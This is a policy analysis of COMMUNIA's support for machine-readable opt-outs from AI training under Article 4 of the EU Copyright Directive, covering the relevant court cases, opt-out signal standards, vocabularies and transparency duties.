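# COMMUNIA Association on machine-readable opt-outs from AI training under Article 4 of the EU Copyright Directive

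## What does Article 4 allow, and why does COMMUNIA defend the opt-out?

The COMMUNIA Association is a network of activists, researchers and practitioners in Europe and the United States that campaigns to expand the public domain and widen access to culture and knowledge. It receives financial support from Arcadia, a charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin. For years it has taken part in the European debate over text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. TDM raises copyright issues because software usually has to copy a work before it can analyse it, and copying needs the rightsholder's permission unless the law provides an exception.

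EU law provides two, in Articles 3 and 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market (the CDSM Directive).

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may mine | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions | Anyone |
| For what purpose | Scientific research | Any purpose, including commercial ones |
| Which works | Works to which they have lawful access | Lawfully accessible works |
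| How long they may keep copies | As long as the research needs them, including to check results | As long as the mining needs them |
| Can rightsholders refuse? | No | Yes, by an express reservation |

The dispute is over the last row. Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply to any work whose rightsholders have "expressly reserved" its use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The mention of machine-readable means refers to content on the open web. Lawyers call a statement reserving use a rights reservation, and most other people call it an opt-out.

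The directive's articles do not mention AI training, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3). This duty, which has applied since August 2025, would make little sense if training fell wholly outside Article 4. That is one reason COMMUNIA cites the Act in support of its own reading.

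### The argument of Policy Paper #15

The fullest defence of this arrangement is in COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #15 on using copyrighted works for teaching the machine*, from April 2023. It argues that training is TDM because machine learning relies on correlations between features of the training data, and the directive's definition of TDM includes analysis that reveals correlations. In support, it cites the European Parliament's summary after the directive's adoption, which gave the development of data analytics and artificial intelligence as a purpose of Article 4, and the Commission's later answer to a parliamentary question, which confirmed this reading.

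COMMUNIA also argues that requiring developers to get permission first (an opt-in) would exclude works whose owners don't manage their rights, because nobody would answer the request. A model learns from works by a vast number of people, many of whom never managed their rights or have stopped doing so. Institutions faced the same difficulty when they tried to clear rights for mass digitisation, and the open internet involves even more rightsholders. COMMUNIA does not estimate how many works an opt-in would exclude.

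With an opt-out, rightsholders can reserve their rights if they want to keep their works out of AI training or license them, individually or collectively. Works whose owners are indifferent or absent stay available, whereas an opt-in would make them unavailable unless their owners agreed. COMMUNIA therefore wants use without permission to remain the default, provided that the Commission helps define technical standards for reservations and developers disclose what they train on.

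The paper also assumes that a trained model stores no copies of the works it learned from, so its argument does not cover models that do. Article 4 allows copying for the purpose of mining. If a model could reproduce a song lyric or a news article from its weights, there would be a further question of whether Article 4 also covers the copy stored in the model.

COMMUNIA ties this to an older and more radical proposal. In its *Policy recommendations* (2022), the association asks that only registered works receive full copyright and that the rest receive only moral rights, such as the right to be named as author. Its reason, given in the earlier *(Original) Policy Recommendations*, is that electronic publishing has brought automatic protection to a growing mass of works whose authors neither need nor want it. Article 4 applies a mild form of the same idea to mining, since only those who ask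 for protection against it receive it. COMMUNIA already thought that copyright protects too much by default when it took up the opt-out, so it was not a neutral broker between creators and AI companies.

### The position from 2019 to 2026

COMMUNIA set out its reading of the two articles in a 2019 guide to putting them into national law, which White and Bogataj Jančič wrote for COMMUNIA and LIBER, an association of European research libraries. They mostly explain the provisions, summarising Article 4 as allowing analysis only of content that rightsholders permit people to mine, and they warn that a poor implementation could severely hamper the use of either exception. LIBER (2019) was more critical when the guide was released. It remained "disappointed in Article 4", which in its opinion wrote a relative scarcity of data into European law and denied start-ups the legal certainty they needed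 to compete. By 2023 COMMUNIA was describing the same provisions as a "forward-looking framework".

COMMUNIA (2025) told the UK Intellectual Property Office that a reservation mechanism for some types of commercial TDM "can be an acceptable compromise", so long as its scope had clear limits. Its priority was a general exception for scientific research, including research that involves AI or produces a model. "Compromise" is weaker than the "fair balance" of 2023. But the UK had no commercial mining exception to defend, and Policy Paper #15 had expressly left other jurisdictions aside, so the difference in wording is weak evidence that COMMUNIA's position had changed.

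In the European Parliament, COMMUNIA defended Article 4 against attempts to narrow it. Axel Voss, a German member, had drafted an own-initiative report (a resolution with no legislative force) that placed the training of generative AI outside the existing copyright framework. By January 2026, a compromise text had softened this to alleged "ambiguities" in how the TDM exceptions apply. COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* called this an improvement but still recommended rejection, arguing that the uncertainty most burdened people trying to comply, such as researchers and developers of public-interest AI.

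COMMUNIA objected most firmly to the compromise text's request that the Commission explore extending the rights of press publishers and broadcasters. The extension would give them "full control" over AI uses of their content and require their "explicit consent", replacing the opt-out with an opt-in for one class of works. COMMUNIA saw no justification for ranking news above other copyright works. Its objection is consistent with its 2022 recommendations, in which it called for clear economic evidence before lawmakers create any new exclusive right, and for any such right to expire unless it has been shown to benefit the public.

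Parliament adopted the report in March 2026 with the press language still in it. COMMUNIA's *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* nonetheless identifies one gain. As the association reads it, the final text recognises that the TDM exceptions apply to AI training. COMMUNIA is an interested party, however, and it also calls the report incoherent. The report does not oblige the Commission to act.

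Three months later the Commission was gathering evidence for a possible copyright reform. COMMUNIA's *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) makes nine recommendations. In the fourth, COMMUNIA asks for legislation to state explicitly that training and developing AI systems are legitimate TDM under Articles 3 and 4, and that research organisations may publish the results under open licences. The others cover topics such as open access to publicly funded research, unfair library licences, technical locks and a levy on commercial AI systems. None concerns opt-out standards, which COMMUNIA had asked the Commission for in 2023. Creative Commons, the licensing nonprofit, proposes both a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs in *Key Issues* (2026), its notes for a follow-up consultation in October.

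This omission does not mean that COMMUNIA has changed its mind. Asking for confirmation of Article 4 includes asking for confirmation of its opt-out, and the submission is mainly about researchers, libraries and public-interest developers. Still, COMMUNIA missed an obvious chance to press for something its preferred model needs.

### Like Company v Google

The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on the first step in COMMUNIA's argument, that training is TDM. Academic opinion is more cautious than COMMUNIA. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, accepts that the exception can cover some operations in training a generative model, "but certainly not all aspects or stages" of a system's life.

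The question reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Like Company v Google* (C-250/25). *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court, describes the dispute. Like Company, which runs Hungarian web portals, alleges that Google trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the portals' articles and reproduced those articles in the chatbot's answers. The Budapest court hearing the claim referred four questions to the Court of Justice, two about training and two about the answers. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose job is to propose a solution to the judges, delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026.

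He advised the Court to declare both training questions inadmissible because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only use that the press publishers' right covers. He still answered the questions for completeness, saying that the TDM exception generally permits the free use of protected works to train a large language model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EuGH-Gutachten*, reports that Szpunar attached two limits. Developers need lawful access, which rules out using pirate sites or circumventing technical protection measures, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepted the common robots.txt file as a suitable way to opt out.

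He treated live retrieval differently. Anyone may repeat the facts in an article, but a chatbot that fetches the article to answer a user may infringe the publisher's right if it gets past a paywall or similar barrier, or if its answer reuses the wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

Szpunar's view on training matches COMMUNIA's, but an Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, also cautions that on the hypothetical matters he will sometimes express "a provisional view only". The judges have begun their deliberations and have set no date for judgment. If the Court follows his advice on admissibility, it will decide the case without addressing training. The European Copyright Society had urged caution for a related reason, calling the reference factually murky.

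### The case for opt-in, and the Berne Convention

Copyright ordinarily requires permission, and supporters of opt-in see no reason to exempt AI developers. COMMUNIA's point about unmanaged works can also be used to argue for opt-in. Someone who has never managed her rights has probably never heard of a rights reservation either, so a developer can't infer what she wants from her silence. Under Article 4, however, her silence has the same effect as permission.

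It is also doubtful that the opt-out gives creators a strong bargaining position. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, points out that a party bargains well when it can walk away with little loss and the other side cannot. A publisher that blocks Google's crawler may lose its place in search results, while a chatbot that loses one publisher can use another. Schrepel is writing about retrieval, and the search problem is smaller for training, where Google offers a separate control. But developers can walk away even more easily in training, because a single illustrator's work is one item among millions and they lose almost nothing by leaving it out. Collective bargaining, which COMMUNIA mentions, might help, but an individual opt-out mostly just lets creators keep their work out of training.

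Policy Paper #15 also does not consider a statutory payment as a middle course, which would keep unmanaged works available and still bring in money for authors. The paper shows that developers cannot ask everyone for permission, but not that they should be able to use works without paying. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* (2025) treats proper remuneration and good, unbiased AI systems as two competing aims for Article 4. COMMUNIA now wants a levy to fund libraries, repositories and other public-interest infrastructure, but expressly not to compensate for individual acts of copying.

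Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief with funding from Meta, defends the opt-out, arguing that requiring a licence for every item would be a major barrier to AI development. But Biga rejects talk of equilibrium, because every rule on access to training data shifts gains from one side to the other. This seems to describe Article 4 more accurately than COMMUNIA's "fair balance".

A separate objection rests on the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which forbids its members to make the enjoyment or exercise of authors' rights depend on a formality, such as registration or a notice on the work. Bersh (2024), in *An Exceptional Formality Under Berne*, argues that Article 4 imposes such a formality, because authors cannot stop others from copying their work for TDM unless they first reserve their rights. Before the directive, Ginsburg (2016) tested opt-outs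 for mass digitisation against the same prohibition. Vyas and Badwal report that Stef van Gompel and Martin Senftleben disagree with Ginsburg and do not regard an opt-out as a prohibited formality.

Policy Paper #15 does not mention the Berne Convention. COMMUNIA comes closest to a reply in its registration proposal, where it asks that any protection beyond what binding treaties require depend on registration. This clause does not resolve Article 4's conflict with Berne, because Berne requires the right to control reproduction. It also does not resolve the conflict created by the proposal's main demand, since a law that gave unregistered foreign works only moral rights would breach the treaty as it stands.

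A better answer comes mostly from Vyas and Badwal. Berne leaves states some freedom over the extent of protection and lets them create exceptions to the reproduction right. If a state may exempt TDM without an opt-out, then including one gives authors more than the treaty requires and is hard to see as a breach. The main question is whether the exception itself passes Berne's three-step test, which requires that it be confined to certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

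Bersh thinks that Article 4 fails this test too. Szpunar considered each of the three steps and found no obstacle. But according to Schrepel, Szpunar also accepted that a market for training licences already exists and that free training would reduce licensing revenue, and an opponent would cite these points under the second step. The opt-out is the natural defence, because rightsholders who reserve the use can still sell licences for it. That defence holds only if rightsholders can make a reservation without great difficulty and crawlers can recognise it.

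## How can a rightsholder opt out in a form that a machine can act on?

Rightsholders can choose among several tools, but none covers every copy of a work. COMMUNIA categorized them in a September 2024 submission to the European AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Location-based signals, such as a robots.txt file, apply to content on a web domain or at a web address. Unit-based signals apply to an individual work or file and consist of metadata or a code computed from the content. Some services, such as the website haveibeentrained.com, collect opt-outs in one place.

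COMMUNIA argues that the choice between location-based and unit-based signals depends on how a rightsholder distributes her work. Only whoever controls a domain can set a location-based signal, and that may not be the rightsholder. Unit-based signals apply wherever a file is hosted, so they better suit works that circulate as separate media files. This analysis closely follows Keller's *Considerations for opt-out compliance policies by AI model developers* (2024), which the European think tank Open Future had published four months earlier. Keller also says that unit-based signals work badly for news sites and software code, which change too often for anyone to label each version.

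### Signals attached to a location

A robots.txt file is a short text file that a site's operator places on the domain for crawlers to read. Each rule names a crawler and the paths it should stay out of:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /photos/
```

With these lines, a site owner asks a crawler called ExampleBot not to fetch anything from the site's photos folder. A bare slash after "Disallow" would cover the whole site, and a longer path could cover a single file. A crawler can ignore the file because it doesn't block access, but companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to using crawlers that follow it.

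The rules in robots.txt apply to crawlers and cannot specify how a crawler may use the content. A site can therefore refuse a company's AI training and stay in its search results only if the company uses crawlers with different names for training and search. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had begun to separate theirs by 2024, but Keller found no common naming convention. Site operators have to keep watching for new crawlers and adding rules to block them.

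In September 2025, Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web traffic, introduced an extension to robots.txt called Content Signals. It lets a site's operator state separate preferences for search, AI training and use as input to an AI system. Keller (2026), in *Divergent Mechanisms, Elusive Vocabularies*, expects it to become a de facto standard because Cloudflare can deploy it at scale. But the Code's robots.txt commitment refers to the version set by the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, so signing the Code does not by itself oblige a developer to read Cloudflare's additions.

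A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, designed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) for Article 4. Its reservation field records whether the rightsholder reserves mining rights. An optional policy field links to further terms, such as contact details and available licences. W3C's *Text and Data Mining Reservation Protocol Community Group* gives three places for these fields: the HTTP headers that a server sends with a page or file, a file at a standard address on the server, or the metadata in a page's HTML.

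TDMRep has no separate category for AI training because the group drafted it before generative AI became a concern. A rightsholder who uses it reserves all TDM, which may include analysis she wants, such as the kind that helps people find her work through search. As with robots.txt, she also needs control of the server or page, and neither signal stays with a work when someone copies it to another site.

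### Signals attached to a work

Rightsholders can record an opt-out in metadata stored inside the file. They can add it before sharing the file, so they don't depend on a platform to do it for them. For photographs, the usual format is the IPTC Photo Metadata Standard, whose PLUS extension has fields for data mining. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) has a broader standard for recording where a media file came from, which can also carry an opt-out.

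Both formats distinguish generative AI training from AI training in general. C2PA also has separate entries for data mining and for a trained model's use of a work. A photographer can therefore opt out of generative AI training without opting out of the analysis that search relies on.

Other people's software can delete metadata, and many platforms do so when a user uploads a file. Metadata is also hard to add to works already in circulation, since the old copies remain unmarked.

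An International Standard Content Code (ISCC) can be recovered after a work's metadata is deleted, because software computes the code from the content itself and anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation. The code identifies the work but does not contain an opt-out. The rightsholder must record her choice in a registry, and a developer must compute codes for its training data and look them up there. Rightsholders could treat training and search differently only if the registry offered separate categories for them. In 2024 Keller considered the approach viable for some kinds of work, but noted that nobody had tested it on datasets of billions of items or used it for TDM opt-outs.

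A registry is also useful only as long as somebody maintains it. Spawning, the company behind haveibeentrained.com, offered a "Do Not Train" registry and a location-based file called ai.txt. Both ended when the company apparently shut down in summer 2025, according to Keller's 2026 brief. Less than a year earlier, COMMUNIA's submission had cited Spawning's service as an example of one that collects opt-outs.

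### One photograph in three places

Suppose a photographer posts a picture on her own site and licenses it to a stock agency, and a stranger then copies it to a blog.

| Signal | Her own site | The agency's site | The stranger's blog |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt or TDMRep | Covered if she sets it | Covered only if the agency sets it | Covered only if the blogger or the blog's host sets it |
| IPTC or C2PA metadata | Covered | Covered if the agency keeps the metadata | Covered if every step of the copying kept the metadata |
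| ISCC code with a registry entry | Covered if developers check the registry | Covered if developers check and the code still matches | Covered if developers check and the code still matches |

Her robots.txt file gives her firm control over only one of the three copies. The agency may have commercial reasons to allow crawlers, and the blogger has probably never thought about crawlers.

Her robots.txt file may not protect even the copy on her own server. If the blogger embeds the picture from her site instead of copying it, a crawler barred from her site can still find the link on the blog and add it to a dataset. Developers could still honor her opt-out by checking her robots.txt file again before they download the image or train on it.

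Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who opposes unlicensed AI training, makes these stray copies his first objection to opt-outs. Newton-Rex (2024) points out in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* that rightsholders don't control every place their work appears. A photograph may turn up in an advertisement on another site, a song in an online video, and a newspaper article in screenshots on social media. He argues that metadata doesn't solve the problem, because it is easily lost (the social network X removes some of it from uploaded images) and because text cannot carry any.

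He is wrong about some text, since PDFs and e-books can hold metadata, but he is right about words on a web page. He also says that existing opt-outs force rightsholders who want to opt out of training to opt out of search too. This claim overlooks C2PA's separate categories, though they help only if developers read them.

Content codes answer Newton-Rex's objection better, at least for a photograph reposted unchanged. He anticipates this and argues that automatic recognition misses modified versions and works contained in other works, such as the lyrics in a recording or the dialogue in a film. A registry entry for a song recording would not identify someone else's cover version, although the composer's rights extend to it.

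Unit-based signals could cover many exact copies that location-based signals miss, if a registry exists and developers use it, but they could not cover everything that copyright protects. Newton-Rex concludes that only an opt-in system gives creators real control. Such a system would at least place the burden of unidentified copies on developers instead of rightsholders.

### Kneschke v LAION

A signal must also be legally valid. The leading German case on this concerned a photograph on an agency's site. Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that offers a free dataset for training image generators. The dataset contains links to 5.85 billion images and a description of each, but not the images themselves.

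LAION built its dataset in the second half of 2021 from an existing American dataset of image addresses. It downloaded the images, used software to check whether they matched their descriptions, and discarded those that did not. One of the downloaded images was a preview of Kneschke's photograph. The agency's terms of use prohibited access to its site by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

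The Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. It held that comparing an image with its description was already TDM, so it did not have to decide whether training a generative model is TDM too. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig*, a law firm's account of the judgment, explains that Kneschke could rely on the agency's notice because he sold his pictures on the agency's terms. The notice was also broad enough to cover LAION's download, although it never mentioned TDM.

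The reservation failed because of its form. The directive gives machine-readable means as one example of an appropriate way to reserve rights, but German law requires them for works available online. In the court's view, software must be able both to capture the text of a reservation and to interpret it so that, as Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* translates the ruling, "in an automated process, the content covered by the reservation is not processed".

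Software could capture the agency's notice, which appeared in both the terms of use and the site's source code. But Kneschke had not shown that software in 2021 could understand it, and the court observed that generative AI systems with that ability only came out at the end of 2022. According to heise online's *AI Training*, LAION's software could match pictures to captions, but the judges would not infer from this that software could evaluate long terms of use.

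A developer that relies on the exception must prove that there was no valid reservation, but the rightsholder must first explain what reservation existed, what form it took and, where relevant, why a machine could read it. Explaining why a machine could read it may require evidence about the state of language technology several years earlier, which few photographers could easily produce.

The court also applied the three-step test, and counted it in LAION's favour that a valid reservation could have prevented the use. This reasoning supports the defence of Article 4 under the Berne Convention, but it assumes that the person who loses out could have opted out. Kneschke could not edit the agency's robots.txt file, so he depended on the agency for any location-based signal.

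### Can a notice in ordinary language be enough?

The lower court had been more sympathetic to such notices. In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's claim under the scientific research exception, which allows no opt-out, so it did not need to rule on the agency's terms. But it suggested that a reservation in natural language could be machine-readable, since AI can now understand such text. D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV* notes that the court referred to the AI Act's duty to identify reservations, including by using state-of-the-art technologies.

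The two Hamburg courts reached different conclusions, but their reasoning was similar. According to Morrison Foerster's *To Scrape or Not to Scrape?*, the lower court also tied its view to the technology available at the time of the scraping. The appeal court applied that condition to 2021 and found the evidence insufficient. Its judgment therefore doesn't establish that a plain-language notice would fail today, and Wolters Kluwer doubts that a court would reach the same result on identical facts from 2025.

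Other courts have put more weight on what crawlers can handle. In October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled in *DPG Media v HowardsHome* that Article 4(3) prescribes no single technical standard, but that automated systems must be able to detect and process the reservation in practice. The case did not concern AI training.

A year later, a Danish court instead accepted a ban on scraping in a website's data policy. The Danish Eastern High Court overturned that decision on 12 May 2026, and a further appeal is pending. According to Hogan Lovells' *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S (Danish Eastern High Court)*, the automated processes "typically used in scraping" must recognise the opt-out and refrain from using the content. A plain-language opt-out would find it harder to meet this test than one based on what the best available AI could understand, because an ordinary scraper might not run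 a language model over every site's terms, even if its owner could afford one.

The argument that plain-language opt-outs should count comes mainly from rightsholders and those who license their works. Haralambos Marmanis, chief technology officer of the Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing company, told The Scholarly Kitchen, a publishing blog, that any unencrypted and accessible text is machine-readable. He said a crawler already extracts titles, headings and keywords from a page, so it could also stop when it finds the words "All rights reserved". On this view, developers who miss a written notice have chosen not to look for it. Marmanis still thinks it prudent to use technical signals too.

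His argument is strong on whether software can understand a notice, and has become stronger as language models have improved. It is weaker on whether software can find the notice and determine what it covers. A crawler that fetches one image may never visit the page with the terms of use, and one reader of the interview described people who claim that a notice on a social media profile protects everything they publish elsewhere. LAION made a similar point on appeal, arguing that software must be able to locate a restriction, understand it and classify it correctly without risk of error, according to the second part of Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*.

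"All rights reserved" is also a poor candidate for an express reservation of TDM. Many sites print it out of habit, so treating it as an opt-out would bring back much of the opt-in system that COMMUNIA opposes. A sentence that specifically refuses AI training is a much better candidate, and ignoring it becomes harder to justify as such sentences become easier for machines to read.

Kneschke has taken his case to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which heard it on 3 September 2026. AFP's *Datensatz für KI-Training* (2026) reports that his lawyer argued that checking one image against one caption was not data mining, while LAION's lawyer called it a textbook example. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, said the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as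 the date of the decision. Even then, the judges may not settle what counts as machine-readable. The appeal court also found LAION's copying lawful under the research exception, and the Federal Court could uphold the result on that ground alone.

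## What would a workable opt-out standard require?

An opt-out can be legally valid but have no effect if a developer's software does not look for that kind of signal or misreads what it covers. In its September 2024 submission to the AI Office, COMMUNIA blamed inconsistent signals for legal uncertainty and higher costs. It asked for a small number of standard identifiers (its term for signals), a detailed vocabulary for what an opt-out covers, and a public registry of opt-outs.

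Today, a photographer cannot know which opt-out signals a developer's software reads, and the developer cannot be sure of having checked every signal the photographer might have used. With a short agreed list of standard identifiers, the photographer could choose one and the developer would have to check for all of them. The list would probably need both a location-based and a unit-based signal, since neither suits every kind of work.

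A registry would let developers look up an owner's choice by content code when a file has lost its metadata. It could also record the date of each opt-out, which would help settle whether the owner opted out before training began.

COMMUNIA's phrase "public registry" could mean one that anyone can consult or one that a public body runs. Spawning's private "Do Not Train" registry closed after taking in several million entries, according to Open Future's *Stakeholder’s consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank's answers to a Commission survey. That closure is a reason to prefer a public operator. Any operator would have to check that people own the works they register, since a false entry could remove someone else's work from training data. Registration would also have to stay optional, because the objection under the Berne Convention would be much stronger if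 registering became the only valid way to opt out.

### Why a vocabulary matters

Suppose two photographers post pictures of wheat fields. The first uses TDMRep, which can only reserve all TDM. The second uses photo metadata to refuse only generative AI training. A company wants to train software that recognises crop disease in photographs. The software generates nothing, so the company may use the second photographer's pictures but not the first's.

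If the company's crawler records both signals as a plain "no", the company loses pictures whose owner didn't object. If the crawler treats both as objections only to generative AI, the company uses the first photographer's work against her wishes.

Open Future's *A vocabulary for opting out of AI training* (2025) proposes three categories to prevent such mistakes. TDM is the broadest and follows the CDSM Directive's definition. AI training falls within TDM, and generative AI training falls within AI training. Refusing a category also refuses everything inside it:

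| Use of the photographs | If she refuses all TDM | If she refuses AI training | If she refuses generative AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting how often a brand of tractor appears | Refused | Still allowed | Still allowed |
| Training software to recognise crop disease | Refused | Refused | Still allowed |
| Training an image generator | Refused | Refused | Refused |

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for robots.txt, approved a working group on AI preferences in January 2025, and the group adopted Open Future's proposal as its starting draft in May. The group aimed to finish by August, when the AI Act's duty to respect opt-outs took effect, but stalled in July. Keller, who wrote the proposal and co-edits the group's draft, describes several disagreements.

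Publishers wanted to add categories for what a finished model does with content, such as summarising an article. AI developers objected, and public-interest groups worried that site owners would gain more control than copyright gives them. Publishers also wanted to refuse AI uses while staying in search results. Companies that run both search engines and AI models replied that search now relies so heavily on AI that it could not include content whose owners had refused AI uses.

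The group also split over whether to keep a category for all TDM. Critics thought it would restrict too many legitimate uses. Its defenders pointed out that generative AI had arrived before rightsholders could refuse it by name. This is a problem for COMMUNIA's request, because a granular vocabulary lets people refuse only the uses that its drafters thought of. Open Future's nested categories address this fairly well, since a rightsholder worried about future uses can still refuse all TDM.

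After meetings in Zurich and Montreal ended without agreement, the chairs cut the draft to two categories. One covers training foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks), and the other covers something like traditional search. Neither category had settled support at the end of 2025.

Cloudflare's Content Signals put all AI training in a single category. A photographer who objects only to image generators cannot use them to say so, so she has to refuse the crop-disease company as well. Really Simple Licensing, a protocol for stating licence and payment terms supported mostly by American publishers, first borrowed vocabulary from the IETF draft and then switched to Cloudflare's. Keller fears that infrastructure companies and large publishers will in effect set the vocabulary while the IETF is still debating it.

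By January 2026 Keller had concluded that agreement on a few signals was neither realistic nor desirable, and that a shared vocabulary was the better goal. COMMUNIA had asked for both. Keller is probably right to put the vocabulary first, because software can translate between two signals that use the same terms but not reliably between two that categorize uses differently. But with only a shared vocabulary, developers would still have to read every signal in circulation, which is the burden COMMUNIA wanted to reduce.

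### When does an opt-out take effect?

COMMUNIA's submission also proposes that after an opt-out, a developer must remove the work from its datasets and stop using it to train new models. The developer would not have to make an existing model unlearn the work. The cut-off would be the date training starts, which the developer would have to record and then publish when it releases the model.

Suppose a developer downloads a photograph on 10 January 2027 and starts training Model A on 1 March. It releases the model on 1 September and publishes 1 March as the cut-off. It starts training Model B on 1 November.

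- If the photographer opts out on 20 February, the developer must remove her picture before it trains Model A.
- If she opts out on 15 March, Model A may keep what it learned from the picture, but the developer must delete the picture from its dataset and leave it out of Model B.

The rule gives developers a fixed dataset to work with, and it favours them in the second case, since Model A may not yet have processed the picture on 15 March. The photographer also learns of the cut-off six months after it has passed, so she can use the published date to check what the developer owed her, but not to act in time.

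In the first case, COMMUNIA's rule requires more than the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice clearly does. The Code's commitments concern opt-outs that developers encounter when crawling the web, so a developer that checked on 10 January has not expressly promised to check again before 1 March.

How the rule applies to updates is less clear. Developers often build a new version by training an old model further. If Model B starts from Model A's parameters, it inherits whatever Model A learned from the photograph, even if the developer has deleted the file. Treating Model B as a new model would therefore do little for the photographer unless the developer trained it from scratch.

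### What if the model has kept a copy?

COMMUNIA's rule on timing, like Policy Paper #15, assumes that a trained model stores no copies of the works. If so, all the copying relevant to copyright is already over when an opt-out arrives after training, so the opt-out should not affect the model's use.

The Munich I Regional Court found otherwise for some song lyrics in *GEMA v OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. It held that fixing the lyrics in OpenAI's model was already a reproduction, according to Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025). GEMA, the German collecting society for musical works, showed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on lyrics by writers it represents, and that ChatGPT users could retrieve them with fairly simple prompts. TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* notes that the court relied on computer science research into memorisation.

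The court left Article 4 available as a basis for training. In Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), Keller interprets the ruling to mean that the exception covers training on lawfully accessible works whose owners have not opted out, provided that the model does not memorise them. On his reading, developers who cannot prevent memorisation with state-of-the-art technology cannot rely on the exception to train on protected works. He welcomes the principle but doubts that developers can prove to a court that a model has not memorised works. He wants a minimum threshold, so that being able to repeat a fifteen-word fragment does not count as memorisation.

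The same chamber extended its reasoning to music on 31 July 2026, in *GEMA v Suno*. GEMA gave Suno's music generator the lyrics, title and style of six compositions but no information about their melodies. It repeated identical prompts between 4 and 176 times and obtained outputs in which the court recognised the original tunes. According to Conventus Law, a legal news site, the court inferred that the melodies must have come from the model, because the same words could fit entirely different music.

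Suno objected that its model's parameters could not hold even 1% of the training data. The court answered that GEMA's claim concerned only six works, and that research links memorisation to how often a work appears in the data. Both points can be true, because a model may retain almost nothing of most works but a recognisable version of a few famous ones. COMMUNIA's assumption would then usually hold for a photograph that appears once but sometimes fail for a hit song that appears thousands of times. The hit song's owner also finds it hardest to opt out, because other people control so many of the copies.

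If the model contains a copy of the work, the date of the opt-out hardly matters. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the exception does not cover that copy, so the owner can object to it even if she never opted out, and COMMUNIA's cut-off could not protect the developer. An output filter might not be enough either, since it would hide the copy without removing it from the model.

Higher courts may still disagree with the German findings. OpenAI's case is under appeal and Suno can appeal too, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court found that an image model did not store its training photographs, as Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe copyright* reports. That decision is also under appeal. It does not directly contradict the German findings because it concerned a different model.

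Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* criticises the OpenAI ruling for treating memorisation as proof of copying. It would instead hold users responsible for copies they obtain through very specific prompts, and require developers to take reasonable precautions such as filters and unlearning. The criticism fits Suno's case less well, because GEMA's prompts contained no music. Still, retrieving a melody can take up to 176 attempts, which is very different from opening a stored file.

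The Munich court did not decide what makes an opt-out valid. OpenAI had argued that the datasets containing the lyrics respected robots.txt, but once the court found copies in the model, it did not need to address that argument.

### How could anyone check?

A rightsholder who has opted out in time usually cannot see the training data to check whether a developer complied. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on. COMMUNIA wants this summary to list the main datasets and describe the other sources, giving the type of data, the time of collection and the opt-out cut-off date for each. For scraped data, it also wants developers to describe the crawling method and provide a weighted list of the top domains. It argues that developers should not be able to withhold this basic information as a trade secret.

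Such a summary would help a large newspaper more than a photographer with one picture on a small site, who would learn very little from it. If the newspaper blocked a developer's crawler in May and the developer reported scraping its domain in July, the newspaper's lawyers would have a reason to ask questions.

Parliament's draft report on copyright and generative AI went much further, calling for "an itemised list identifying each copyright-protected content used for training". COMMUNIA said in January 2026 that it supports transparency that complements the opt-out, but that this proposal could not be implemented because developers train large models on vast and varied datasets.

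COMMUNIA's objection is convincing against a list of protected works, since the developer would have to determine the copyright status of billions of files, but less so against a searchable index of addresses or content codes. LAION published links to all the images in its dataset without working out who owned them. A similar index would let the photographer search for her picture, though it would miss altered copies and might reveal more about the dataset than a commercial developer wants competitors to know.

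The draft also contained a presumption that a developer that failed to meet its transparency duties had used a work. COMMUNIA considered this more reasonable once Parliament's negotiators let developers rebut it. Such a presumption would help the photographer even without an index, because a developer that disclosed too little would have to show that it had not used her picture.

The Code already provides a smaller check by requiring signatories to publish information about their crawlers and how they handle opt-outs, and to let rightsholders subscribe to automatic notices when this information changes. Site operators can then learn about new crawlers without constantly searching for them, but they still cannot see what the crawlers collected.

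### The Commission's list of protocols

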